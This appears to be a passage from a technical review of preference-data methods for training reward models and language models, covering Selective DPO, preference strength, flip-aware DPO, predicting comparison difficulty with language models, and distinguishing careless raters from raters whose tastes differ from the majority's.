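Selective DPO's gain over DPO is large, but its gain over WPO is at most 2.7 points. Without length correction, its advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 grows from 12.0 to 16.4 points for Mistral and from 6.7 to 9.8 for Llama, and the team acknowledges that the method tends to favour longer responses. The team also chose the 50% cutoff from tests on AlpacaEval 2 prompts, which probably helps the result on that benchmark. Training the six extra models, each on half the data, takes about as much compute as three ordinary DPO runs.

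Most of the benefit came from leaving out hard comparisons, and sorting the easy ones made little difference. The best share to keep rose with model size, from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to 81% for the 14-billion version, on a dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. The 7-billion version also gained less from a difficulty ranking made by the 3-billion version than from its own. Both results fit the idea that some comparisons are too hard for a particular model. They also suggest that very few comparisons might need to be dropped for a much larger model, though three sizes and one dataset are too few to extrapolate from confidently.

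The evidence that the hard comparisons weren't mislabelled is weaker. The team reversed the labels on the hardest 40%, and performance still fell. But if 30% of those labels had been wrong, reversing all of them would have left 70% wrong, so the test shows only that most of the labels were right. Training on hard comparisons also hurt performance more on UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than on the smaller, cleaner dataset, so errors may well explain part of the effect.

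Validation loss can't distinguish between the reasons a comparison is hard. If the models score the two summaries equally, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69, and the loss would be the same if they scored the two programs equally. For the parking fine, models that have learned the raters' taste might score the answer with the invented regulation higher, by a gap of 2. A label for that answer would have a loss of 0.13, so Selective DPO would treat it as easy and keep it. The label from the one rater who looked up the regulation would have a loss of 2.13, and Selective DPO would probably drop it.

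### Measuring the strength of a preference

An earlier method tried to treat wrong labels and near-ties differently. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, shuffling the order each time. It defined a comparison's preference strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged across the ten models. This average was negative for about a quarter of the training data, even though the models had trained on those labels.

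In one comparison, with a preference strength of −5.86, the prompt was "How do you study for a test efficiently?" and the rater preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice. In another, a near-tie with a strength of 0.003, the user wanted a running routine and both responses asked what sort of running or program they had in mind.

As a check, the team had GPT-4 label the validation data. Its labels matched the original ones on 96% of the 500 comparisons with the highest strength, 54% of those with a strength near zero, and only 16% of the 500 with the lowest. The team then divided the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Training on either of the lowest two tenths made the reward model worse on the validation set. Training on either of the next two left it at about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Each of the other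 six improved it, although the highest tenth did not give the best result.

These results support Wang, Zheng and colleagues' proposal to reverse the labels that look wrong, use soft targets for near-ties, and train on the rest with a margin that depends on preference strength. They also help explain why reversing labels did so little for Selective DPO. The hardest 40% of a dataset can include many near-ties, and reversing a near-tie achieves nothing. However, ten models trained on the same labels will share any bias in those labels, so their vote would not expose the invented regulation.

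Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, make a mathematical case for preferring large gaps. Suppose a share $p$ of raters would prefer the first response. The ideal loss uses $p$ as its target, but a dataset with one label per comparison uses 1. If the label names the more popular response and the reward model gives it a gap of $\Delta$, the squared error in the loss is

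$$\big[(1-p)\,\Delta\big]^2$$

Lin and colleagues average the two factors separately and conclude that the error shrinks as $p$ rises. But they also set $p=\sigma(\Delta)$, so the factors aren't independent. The error is 0 at a gap of 0, peaks at a gap of about 1.3, and then falls. Their conclusion is more accurate for the pull on the model. At a gap of 0, the ideal pull is 0, but a single label pulls with a strength of 0.5 in one direction or the other. At a gap of 4, a label for the better response pulls with a strength of only 0.02, so there is little error.

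They report that reward models trained on the filtered data had higher "calibrated accuracy" and led to better language models. Calibrated accuracy is the accuracy implied by the gaps between the scores a reward model gives the two responses in each comparison. Training on clear-cut comparisons tends to widen those gaps, so calibrated accuracy could rise even if the reward model doesn't choose correctly more often.

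### FA-DPO estimates a flip chance for each comparison

Instead of dropping hard comparisons, one can estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same flip model as Luo and colleagues but predict the flip chance $\varepsilon$ from the text:

$$\varepsilon=\sigma(\omega\cdot h+\omega_0)$$

The list $h$ contains six features, two each for the responses' lengths, their predictability under the language model, and the implicit rewards the model gives them. In each pair, one feature is the average over the two responses and the other is the size of the difference between them. The method, FA-DPO, first trains the language model for a while so that its predictability scores and implicit rewards are informative, then alternates between updating the weights $\omega$ and updating the language model.

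FA-DPO ignores a label if the chance that it was flipped is 50%, and counts it in favor of the other response if the chance is higher. It can do this without knowing who gave the label.

The test added flips to UltraFeedback and measured how often each trained model's implicit reward favoured the right response on clean test data:

| Model and share of labels flipped | DPO | Best other method | FA-DPO |
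|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, none | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1B, 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40% | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, 40% | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The simulation made the flips unusually easy to find. It calculated a flip chance from the text features and flipped a label only if that chance exceeded 80%, so the features determined exactly which labels were wrong. Xu and colleagues restricted FA-DPO to the lengths, but its estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the simulated flip chances. Pythia's accuracy was even higher with 40% of labels flipped than the 67.2% it reached with 10% flipped. In the more realistic row, without added flips, accuracy rose by 4.8 points over DPO, but the win rate of the model's answers did not improve (66.9% against 67.0%).

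FA-DPO also can't learn that raters favour longer responses. Swapping the two responses doesn't change its features, so they can show that one response is 300 words longer but not whether the rater chose it. FA-DPO could learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but it would then discount a label for the shorter response as much as one for the longer response. Near-ties don't help it estimate the flip chance, because an even split stays even when labels are flipped at random.

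### What close comparisons can teach

The argument for keeping close comparisons starts from the Bradley–Terry model. The information that one label gives about the size of the quality gap, which statisticians call Fisher information, is

$$I(\Delta)=\sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

The information from one label is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. One label on a near-tie therefore provides as much information about the size of the gap as 14 labels on a comparison with a gap of 4, where nearly everyone gives the same answer. Random errors increase the relative advantage of close comparisons. If a fifth of labels are flipped, the information falls to 0.09 at a gap of 0 and to 0.02 at a gap of 2.

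But this information is about the size of the gap between the responses, and a label on a near-tie is a poor guide to which one is better. The formula also assumes that raters respond to quality. If they choose the longer response whenever they are unsure, close comparisons reveal a lot about how much they like length. This may be why the reward model learned nothing when trained only on labels with a preference strength near zero.

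Training on vote shares as soft targets can keep close comparisons in the data without overstating the agreement among raters. A 3-to-2 vote gives a target of 0.6, which pulls an undecided model's prediction of 0.5 upward with a strength of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a unanimous vote. If the model predicts more than 0.6, the same target pulls its prediction down.

A share based on five votes is imprecise, but Lin and colleagues argue against collecting enough votes to fix this. They calculate that estimating a true share between 30% and 70% to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 votes, depending on the confidence required. Training doesn't need an accurate share for each comparison. The loss is linear in the target, so overestimates and underestimates cancel across similar comparisons, as long as the model generalizes from them instead of memorizing each one.

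*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) extends this to graded labels such as "slightly better". It assumes that each rater's grade, converted to a number between 0 and 1, equals on average the vote share, meaning the share of people who prefer the response. If 60% of people prefer a response, a binary label of 1 or 0 has a variance of 0.24. If half the raters instead give 0.5 and half give 0.7, the average is still 0.6 but the variance is only 0.01. The benefit depends on the assumption, which fails if raters use "slightly better" for a response that nine out of ten people would choose. The disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined also suggest that a vote share near one half is poor evidence that the responses are equally good.

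Selective DPO itself provides some evidence for keeping hard comparisons. Its 14-billion model did best with more of them than its 3-billion model, and keeping only a small, very easy share of the data gave worse results. Selective DPO seems to conflict with methods that favour small margins, partly because they measure difficulty at different times. Before training, a model may barely distinguish two programs although one is clearly better, so the comparison has a small margin but is useful for training. If models trained on other comparisons learn to tell the programs apart, the validation loss is low and Selective DPO keeps the comparison too. It drops comparisons that remain difficult after such training, which are more likely to be mislabelled, too close to call or too hard for the model.

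The effect of dropping close comparisons also depends on the benchmark. It may do little harm if the goal is for a small model to write generally better answers. But as models improve, their responses become harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues noted, so a rule that always drops close comparisons would discard more and more of the data.

Another option is to adjust the weights to improve performance on validation data. *DORM*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, does this after setting initial weights from the model's uncertainty and from disagreement between predictions. This approach avoids deciding in advance that hard comparisons deserve less weight, but it works only if the hard comparisons in the validation data are labeled correctly. That is a concern because, in experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters failed to notice when someone swapped their recorded preference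 for the opposite one, and reward models trained on such unstable labels showed no visible change in standard evaluation metrics.

### When raters can't check the answer

Giving hard comparisons low weight can improve what a reward model learns, as well as limit damage, if the model can generalize from answers that people can check. Suppose raters choose the factually accurate response 90% of the time when the facts are easy to check and 55% of the time when they are not. With equal numbers of both, the accurate response wins 72.5% of the time, and a reward model that applies one standard throughout learns a gap of 0.97 log-odds between accurate and inaccurate responses. If the hard-to-check labels have a weight of 0.1, the gap rises to 1.9, close to the 2.2 it would learn from the easy comparisons alone.

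This works only if the reward model can detect inaccurate answers in both settings. If it can't distinguish a real traffic regulation from an invented one, placing a higher value on accuracy won't help it choose between them. Removing the hard-to-check labels then leaves the model to score those answers using features that predicted raters' preferences elsewhere, such as a confident tone.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 ICML workshop paper, builds the raters' limits into the preference model instead. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match her true preferences, given gaps in her knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. In a test where raters were likely to give unreliable feedback, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factuality than models trained with existing methods. That is the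 intended direction, but a model can give factuality more weight without identifying the accurate answer more often.

Adjusting for difficulty can reveal a preference that raters can barely express, but it can also magnify their mistakes. Suppose, as in am-ELO, that a factor $\beta$ multiplies the quality gap $\Delta$, so that raters choose the accurate response with probability $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If they choose it 55% of the time, the estimated gap is 0.20 in the ordinary model, where $\beta=1$, but 2.0 if $\beta$ is set to 0.1 for facts that are hard to check. Under the adjusted model, raters care a great deal about accuracy but can barely detect it. However, someone has to supply $\beta$, and a value of 0.2 would give a gap of only 1.0. And if a convincing fabrication leads raters to choose the accurate response only 45% of the time, setting $\beta=0.1$ magnifies their error tenfold,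 from a gap of −0.20 to −2.0.

Later work has made some progress on learning such a factor from data. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns how each rater's expertise varies with the context, together with the reward model. The method assumes that no rater is adversarial and uses trusted validation labels to choose the final model. In related work, Daniels and colleagues specified the expertise themselves and left its estimation as a separate problem. RAPL, which Hosseini and colleagues also describe, estimates the reliability of each judgement and uses the estimates to weight the training of a reward model.

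Changing how people supervise the model may help more than changing the weights on their labels. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* used small language models and people short of time to simulate unreliable demonstrations and comparisons, and found that refining the labels helped more than preference optimization. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes showing comparisons to the same raters under two conditions and flagging those on which many raters change their answer, so that researchers can review, revise or exclude them. Researchers could add the text of the real regulation to the parking fine comparison, and raters could then give a label that deserves full weight. But raters who consistently believe in the invented regulation wouldn't change their answers, so the test wouldn't flag such comparisons and someone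 would have to select them by subject.

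## Can a model's estimate of difficulty replace one measured from people?

Measuring a comparison's difficulty takes several labels, but most preference data has only one per comparison. A model that predicted difficulty from the text of the prompt and responses would save the cost of repeated labels, if its predictions matched what people find hard. Most of the evidence on whether models can do this comes from exam questions, which have known answers and many human test-takers. Only a few studies compare predictions with human disagreement over preference labels, and their results are mostly weaker.

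### Ways to predict difficulty

The simplest method is to ask a language model to rate an item's difficulty, say from 1 to 10. To do this, the model needs some idea of what counts as a 6 for the people in question, which it doesn't need if it is asked which of two items is harder. After each item has been paired with many others, its difficulty can be estimated by counting how often the model picked it as the harder one, or by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with difficulty in place of quality. In preference data each item is itself a comparison, so the language model would have to judge whether choosing between the two rice answers is harder than choosing between the two parking fine answers.

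For preferences, one can also ask the model what share of people would choose the first response. If the answer is $\hat p$, the predicted variance of the labels is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is highest at an even split. One can instead ask the model for its own choice many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities it assigns to each verdict.

Developers who already have items with measured difficulty can train a model to predict difficulty from an item's text, or from a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the text). This requires thousands of items with repeated human labels, according to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025).

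Another approach is to have many models answer the same questions and fit an item response model to their results, as if the models were students. John Lalor and colleagues proposed such artificial crowds in 2019, and Land and Bikel used a crowd of 114 models. The method needs an answer key or a way to infer one.

Finally, one can estimate difficulty with reward models. A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses suggests that the comparison is hard, as does disagreement among several reward models. Unlike the validation loss in Selective DPO, neither measure needs a label for the comparison. But both measure what is hard for reward models, which may differ from what is hard for people.

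### What exam questions show

*Question Difficulty Ranking for Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension* (Raina and Gales, 2024) tested several of these methods on 658 questions for learners of English. Pretests on learners had measured each question's difficulty on the Rasch scale. ChatGPT-3.5 rated each question 250 times, and the averaged ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with measured difficulty. When it instead compared each question with 250 others, the correlation was 0.40. A classifier trained on about 100,000 other questions to distinguish middle-school, high-school and college level reached 0.39, and averaging its ranking with the one from ChatGPT's comparisons gave 0.44.

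The difficulty of medical questions seemed harder to predict. In a 2024 competition on 667 retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the winning entry's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.25 with measured difficulty. One explanation is that the exam's writers follow rules against wordiness, irrelevant detail and grammatical hints, which removes many of the surface features that a text predictor could use.

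In October 2026, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, returned to these questions and added 528 from PANCE, the licensing exam for physician assistants in the United States. Six open-weight models rated each question and compared it with at least 40 others, in both orders. Thirteen models also answered the questions as simulated examinees. The team chose the best source of each signal on a training set and combined it with simple features such as question length. On the held-out questions, the rank correlations with measured difficulty were:

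| Basis of the prediction | USMLE (201 questions) | PANCE (158 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| Simple features and ratings | 0.357 | 0.424 |
| Simple features and simulated examinees | 0.379 | 0.403 |
| Simple features and pairwise judgements | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| All of these | 0.436 | 0.494 |
| One rating from Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.488 |

The best correlation on USMLE, 0.447, came from leaving out the ratings. There were so few test questions that its 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 0.55, and the gains from adding other signals to the pairwise judgements could be chance. A correlation of about 0.45 corresponds to ordering roughly 65% of pairs correctly. Gemma 4 31B, the best pairwise judge, got about 64% of pairs right on each exam, and over 80% of the pairs furthest apart in difficulty.

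Pairwise comparison has a smaller advantage over rating here than in 2024. On the training questions, Gemma 4's comparisons beat its ratings by 0.424 to 0.349 on USMLE and by 0.439 to 0.411 on PANCE. The USMLE comparisons took about 27,000 model calls, against 667 for the ratings, although 10 to 15 comparisons per question would have been nearly as accurate for most models. More comparisons did not make up for a model's poor judgement. Gemma 3 27B chose the same question in both orders 82% of the time on PANCE, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with measured difficulty.

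In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, the same researchers (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested whether an explicit description of difficulty helps models estimate it. They gave Claude Opus 5 the training questions with their measured difficulty and had it write a guide to what makes questions hard. Twelve models then rated the held-out questions with and without the guide. All five commercial models ranked the questions less accurately with the guide on both exams, though the drop was slight for Claude Opus 5. Results for the open-weight models were mixed. The guide did lead models to use more of the rating scale, and most of the commercial models became better at sorting questions into five broad bands.

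Question difficulty is much easier to predict for some exams. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* cites a study by Razavi and Powers of 5,170 mathematics and reading questions for children from kindergarten to fifth grade. A language model scored each question on features developed with experts, and a second model predicted difficulty from these scores. The predictions correlated with measured difficulty at up to 0.87. Questions for six school years probably differ far more in difficulty than questions for one group of medical graduates, which would make them easier to rank.

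### Why stronger models may misjudge what people find hard

A model that answers 98% of 201 questions correctly gets only four wrong, so its right and wrong answers can't rank the other 197 by difficulty. The probability it assigns to the right answer carries more information, but for a very capable model even that may barely vary between questions. On the USMLE training questions, this probability correlated with human difficulty at only 0.02 for GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 0.27 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Size alone doesn't determine the correlation, since another 120-billion-parameter model reached 0.28 on USMLE but only 0.06 on PANCE. Being weak isn't enough either, since Mistral 7B reached only 0.13 on USMLE. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a useful simulated examinee needs enough skill for its mistakes to resemble people's, but not so much that it makes hardly any.

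Telling a strong model to act like a weak student doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues, cited by Xiong and colleagues, told more than 20 models to imitate low, average or high ability, and the models' performance did not reliably match the level requested. The most capable models were particularly bad at suppressing what they had learned.

Strong models estimate difficulty better by rating questions than by answering them, but their ratings are too low. The ratings were percentiles, so a model that used the scale correctly would average about 50. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 19 on USMLE and 12 on PANCE, and never rated a PANCE question above 58. Gemma 3 27B averaged 53 on USMLE and 47 on PANCE, much closer to 50, but ranked the questions far less accurately.

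One PANCE question suggests how this happens. It asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive coil. The answer is Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The reasoning is short, but courses rarely teach this contraindication, and the patient's other conditions look like more familiar warning signs. A language model may retrieve a rare fact as easily as a common one. One of the guides that Claude Opus 5 wrote includes a warning against treating a question as easy because the fact seems elementary for a language model.

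The parking fine comparison could mislead a strong model in the same way. If the model detects the invented regulation, it may predict that nearly everyone will reject that response, although most raters never look the regulation up. It also reads a two-page answer about rice without getting tired or skipping to the end. Predicting how difficult people will find a comparison requires estimating what they will overlook, which is a different skill from judging the responses well.

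### Tests on preference data

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can detect comparisons on which people disagree. They used 500 held-out comparisons each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and treated a small gap between a model's scores for the two responses as a prediction of disagreement. They then measured the probability that a disputed comparison gets a higher predicted disagreement than one on which raters agree, so guessing would score 0.5. A small gap did not predict disagreement. Six reward models that they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger public ones scored 0.40 and 0.49.

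Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that predicts both a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response. The standard deviation represents how much people differ about that response. For responses $A$ and $B$, they calculated

$$|\mu_A-\mu_B|-\lambda(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)$$

and predicted more disagreement when this number was lower, choosing $\lambda$ on separate data. Two responses can then have very different means and still count as disputed. The method scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another model, which predicted the whole distribution of 1-to-5 ratings for each HelpSteer2 response, scored 0.65.

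Language models used as judges also give weak signals of difficulty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the spread of a judge's probabilities with the spread of human judgements on 961 comparisons from MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27, depending on the prompt. On HelpSteer2-Preference there was no correlation, and the judges strongly favoured responses in one position. When GPT-4o rated single responses, its uncertainty correlated with human disagreement about correctness (0.36) but not with disagreement about verbosity.

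How well a model predicts human disagreement depends on how it is prompted and trained. Ni and colleagues tried 60 combinations of model and prompt on five datasets, one of HelpSteer2 preferences and four about hate speech or emotions. In 95% of matched tests, asking a model directly for the share of people who would give a label predicted the variance of human labels better than sampling ten answers did. On items where people were divided, models trained to reason towards a single verifiable answer predicted the split worse than ordinary chat models did. Adding five worked examples to the prompt usually made the predictions for HelpSteer2 worse.

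The highest correlations come from *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which tested a reward model's predictions against estimated vote shares on 150 comparisons. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. However, the vote shares were averages of three people's guesses about how many out of ten would prefer each response, not real votes.

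A model's predictions can also correlate well with vote shares because it predicts which response wins, even if it can't predict how difficult each comparison is. Suppose that 95%, 60%, 40% and 5% of people prefer the first response in four comparisons, and a model predicts 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. The correlation is 0.84, yet the model predicts the same amount of disagreement for all four. Padmakumar and colleagues' figures are therefore not comparable with the 0.27 for GPT-4o, which measures disagreement alone.

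All four studies used models from 2025 or earlier. The newer models in the medical tests might do better on preferences, but their exam results can't show that. Exam questions have right answers, whereas people may disagree about a preference even when none of them finds it hard to judge.

### The ceiling set by noisy measurement

A low correlation can also result from errors in the human measurement. Suppose measured difficulty $X$ is the sum of true difficulty $T$ and a random error that is unrelated to it. Test theorists call the share of the variance of $X$ that comes from $T$ the reliability of the measurement, a different quantity from a rater's reliability. If this share is $R$, a perfect predictor, which outputs $T$ itself, has a correlation with $X$ of

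$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,X)}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\,\sigma_X}=\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_X}=\sqrt R$$

With $R=0.5$, even a perfect predictor reaches only 0.71.

Preference datasets can fall well below that. Suppose 90% of people prefer the same response on half of the comparisons and 60% do so on the other half. Two random raters then disagree 18% of the time on the first kind and 48% on the second. If the only measure of difficulty is how often the raters of a comparison disagree with one another, the ceiling depends on their number:

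| Raters per comparison | Reliability of the measurement | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

If the MT-Bench comparisons resembled this example and had four judgements each, GPT-4o's 0.27 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 with true disagreement. Noise affects Zhang and colleagues' measure too. In the same example, a perfect predictor would score only 0.76 at telling split votes from unanimous ones among four raters, so 0.65 is better than it first appears. But noise only pulls scores towards 0.5, so it can't have reduced a strong predictor's score to the reward models' 0.40 to 0.49. Noise also does little to explain the medical results, because far more people answer an exam question than label a comparison.

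One can estimate the ceiling for a real dataset by splitting the raters into two groups, as Cong and colleagues did with their graders, and measuring item difficulty separately in each group. The correlation between the two sets of difficulties is the reliability of a measurement from one group.

Even many raters can give a misleading measure of difficulty if the abler ones get harder comparisons. For 448 of their reading questions, Raina and Gales compared the share of learners who answered correctly with the Rasch difficulty. The rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.97 within each level of the exam but 0.72 across all levels, because learners of different ability had taken different levels. Vote shares from unequal groups of raters would have the same flaw, which would make a good predictor of difficulty look worse than it is.

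### What replacement would require

A predicted difficulty has to match new raters' behaviour at least as well as the measured difficulty it replaces. In the example above, difficulties measured from two separate groups of four raters have a correlation of 0.29 with each other, while a perfect prediction would have a correlation of 0.54 with either group's measurement. A prediction whose correlation with true difficulty is above 0.54 would therefore beat four raters, and one at 0.45 would equal three. If the medical results carried over to preferences, which nobody has shown, a prediction could be about as informative on difficulty as three extra labels, but the labels would also be evidence of which response is better.

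A model's estimates of difficulty must also match those measured from people on new subjects. Padmakumar and colleagues' reward model had a correlation of 0.73 with estimated vote shares on the four datasets it was trained on, but 0.38 on two others. Testing programming, medicine and creative writing separately would show where the predictions fail, which a single average could hide.

Weighting also depends on the difficulty values themselves, not just their order. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of PANCE questions had a respectable rank correlation of 0.41 with measured difficulty, but they averaged 12 out of 100. A weighting rule that used these ratings directly would treat nearly every question as easy. Calibrating the ratings on some items with measured difficulty can correct the scale without changing the order.

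Finally, models trained with predicted difficulty must do as well as models trained with measured difficulty. A fair test would train the same model with equal weights, weights based on measured difficulty, weights based on predicted difficulty, and those predicted weights shuffled among the comparisons. The shuffled version would show whether any gain comes from knowing which comparisons are hard or just from weighting them unequally.

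Padmakumar and colleagues carried out part of such a test. They sampled ten votes per comparison from Llama-3 70B and calculated a margin $m$ that is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.8 for 9 to 1 and 0 for an even split. They then trained a reward model with the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, which favors a wider gap $\Delta$ where the simulated votes agree. The reward model's correlation with estimated vote shares rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with one. It fell slightly on two of the six datasets, though each had only 25 test comparisons. They call margins from real votes the gold standard but considered them too expensive, so the experiment can't show how close the simulated margins came to that standard.

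### Starting from a prediction and adding labels

Xiong and colleagues conclude that their correlations don't justify dropping pretests, but that predictions could help estimate difficulty when few people have answered a question. They cite Robert Mislevy's 1988 work on using side information like this in item response models. In Bayesian terms, the prediction supplies the prior and the human labels update it. In GLAD, for example, each comparison could have its own prior for ease, rather than one prior shared by all comparisons.

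The calculation is simplest for vote shares. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer the short answer about rice. To decide how much to trust it, one looks at past comparisons with the same prediction and many labels. If their true vote shares had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points around 80%, a beta distribution, the usual prior for a proportion, is worth

$$\frac{0.8\times0.2}{0.15^2}-1\approx6$$

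imaginary votes, 4.8 for the short answer and 1.2 for the long one. Now five raters vote 3 to 2 for the short answer. Adding the real votes to the imaginary ones gives a vote share of

$$\frac{4.8+3}{6+5}=71\%$$

This lies between the predicted 80% and the observed 60%. The same distribution gives the chance that two further raters will disagree, which serves as the estimate of difficulty:

| Real votes, short to long | Vote share from real votes | Vote share with the prediction | Chance that two further raters disagree |
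|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unknown | 80% | 27% |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 89% | 18% |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 71% | 38% |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 53% | 46% |
| 30 to 20 | 60% | 62% | 46% |

When the model's prediction is combined with the observed votes, five unanimous votes no longer imply that a comparison is perfectly easy. With 50 votes, the prediction has little effect. The combined vote share can also serve as a soft target in training.

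A confident prediction that is wrong takes longer to correct. Suppose the model detects the invented parking regulation and predicts that 90% of raters will prefer the honest response, when only 20% do. If this prediction also counts as six votes and exactly 20% of the real votes favor the honest response, the estimate does not fall below 50% until there are more than eight real votes. The strength of the prior should therefore be based on data from the same subject, since a model that predicts votes on recipes accurately may be useless for votes on traffic law. Because the model is right about the regulation here, its own choice of response could still be better evidence of quality than the raters' votes.

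A team could also use the model's predictions to send the comparisons with the highest predicted disagreement to more raters and accept one label on the rest. It should still collect repeat labels on a random sample of the comparisons that the model rates as easy, because it would otherwise miss those on which raters actually disagree.

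## How can a mistaken rater be told from one who disagrees?

Having several raters label the same comparison shows where they disagree, but carelessness and differences in taste can both cause disagreement. Most methods for estimating reliability assume that each comparison has one right answer, so they count a rater's unusual taste as mistakes.

### What happens to a consistent minority

Suppose 70% of raters prefer brief answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. They all read carefully and never contradict themselves. In a fifth of the comparisons, both responses are correct and differ only in their amount of detail. In the rest, one response contains an obvious error, and every rater rejects it.

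Given enough labels, a one-truth model such as Dawid–Skene will treat the majority's choice as correct on every comparison. The majority, who like brief answers, then get a reliability of 1, while the minority match those choices on only 80% of comparisons and get a reliability of 0.8. If smoothing keeps the majority's reliability at 0.98, each majority vote has a log-odds weight of 3.89, compared with 1.39 for each minority vote.

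When five randomly chosen raters compare two answers that differ only in detail, the more detailed answer wins 16% of the time in a plain majority vote. With the weights, it needs four of the five votes and wins 3% of the time. If a developer instead multiplies the training loss by these weights, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to 13%. The minority also loses influence on comparisons where one answer has an obvious error, even though its members always judge these correctly.

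If the two answers in every comparison differ only in how detailed they are, the minority has a reliability of 0, so both Dawid–Skene and Crowd-BT would count each of the minority's votes for a detailed answer as evidence for the brief one.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated a similar situation with 150 raters, a fifth of them in the minority, and 500 items with five labels each. Five one-truth methods became steadily worse at recovering the minority's opinions as the groups disagreed on more items, but still recovered the majority's. Estimates of rater competence also suffered. Those from MACE, a one-truth model in which raters either answer correctly or guess, had an average correlation of only 0.58 with the true values, so a researcher who trusted them could mistake good raters for bad ones.

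### Four raters with the same reliability

Suppose four raters each agree with the majority on 80% of comparisons, for different reasons. Mia flips a coin on 40% of comparisons, and Noor clicks the first response on 40%. Olga likes detail. Pia has no such taste, but she thinks that "helpful" in the instructions means "thorough". If the order of responses is random, and Mia and Noor lapse at random moments, some simple tests would give these results:

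| Rater | Matches herself on a repeat | Matches herself with the order swapped | Agrees with another rater of the same kind | Rejects obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, who guesses | 68% | 68% | 68% | 80% |
| Noor, who clicks the first response | 76% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| Olga, who likes detail | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pia, who misread the instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

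Repeated comparisons and comparisons with an obvious error both expose Mia and Noor, and swapping the order of the responses also shows why Noor contradicts herself. Agreement within a group is also useful evidence. Two raters with a reliability of 0.8 and independent errors should agree 68% of the time, but two raters like Olga always agree. A group that agrees this closely, while disagreeing with everyone else, is not making random mistakes. Its members could still share a false belief, such as that the invented parking regulation is real. Known-answer checks would catch that only if they covered traffic law.

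None of the tests distinguishes Olga from Pia. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters may read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and that each rater can be perfectly consistent while answering a different question. To find such raters, they suggest interviewing people about how they interpret the criteria, or using differential item functioning, a technique from test theory that looks for items that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on what the test measures. Clearer instructions would also help, because Pia would change her labels if she learned that thoroughness was not the aim.

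### How consistent are real raters?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. If a rater departs from her usual preference independently each time, a 68% match rate means she gives her usual answer about 80% of the time. The match rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when the original label was "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) when it was "slightly better", so the study used only the stronger preferences to test models. With so few comparisons, though, the difference could be due to chance.

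A rater's agreement with herself is most informative when compared with her agreement with others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to score the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. All the repeat scores were within one point of the originals, but Krippendorff's alpha between raters was only 0.373 for overall similarity. This suggests that each person applied a steady standard but that standards differed between people, although a one-point allowance is generous on a five-point scale, and judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better response.

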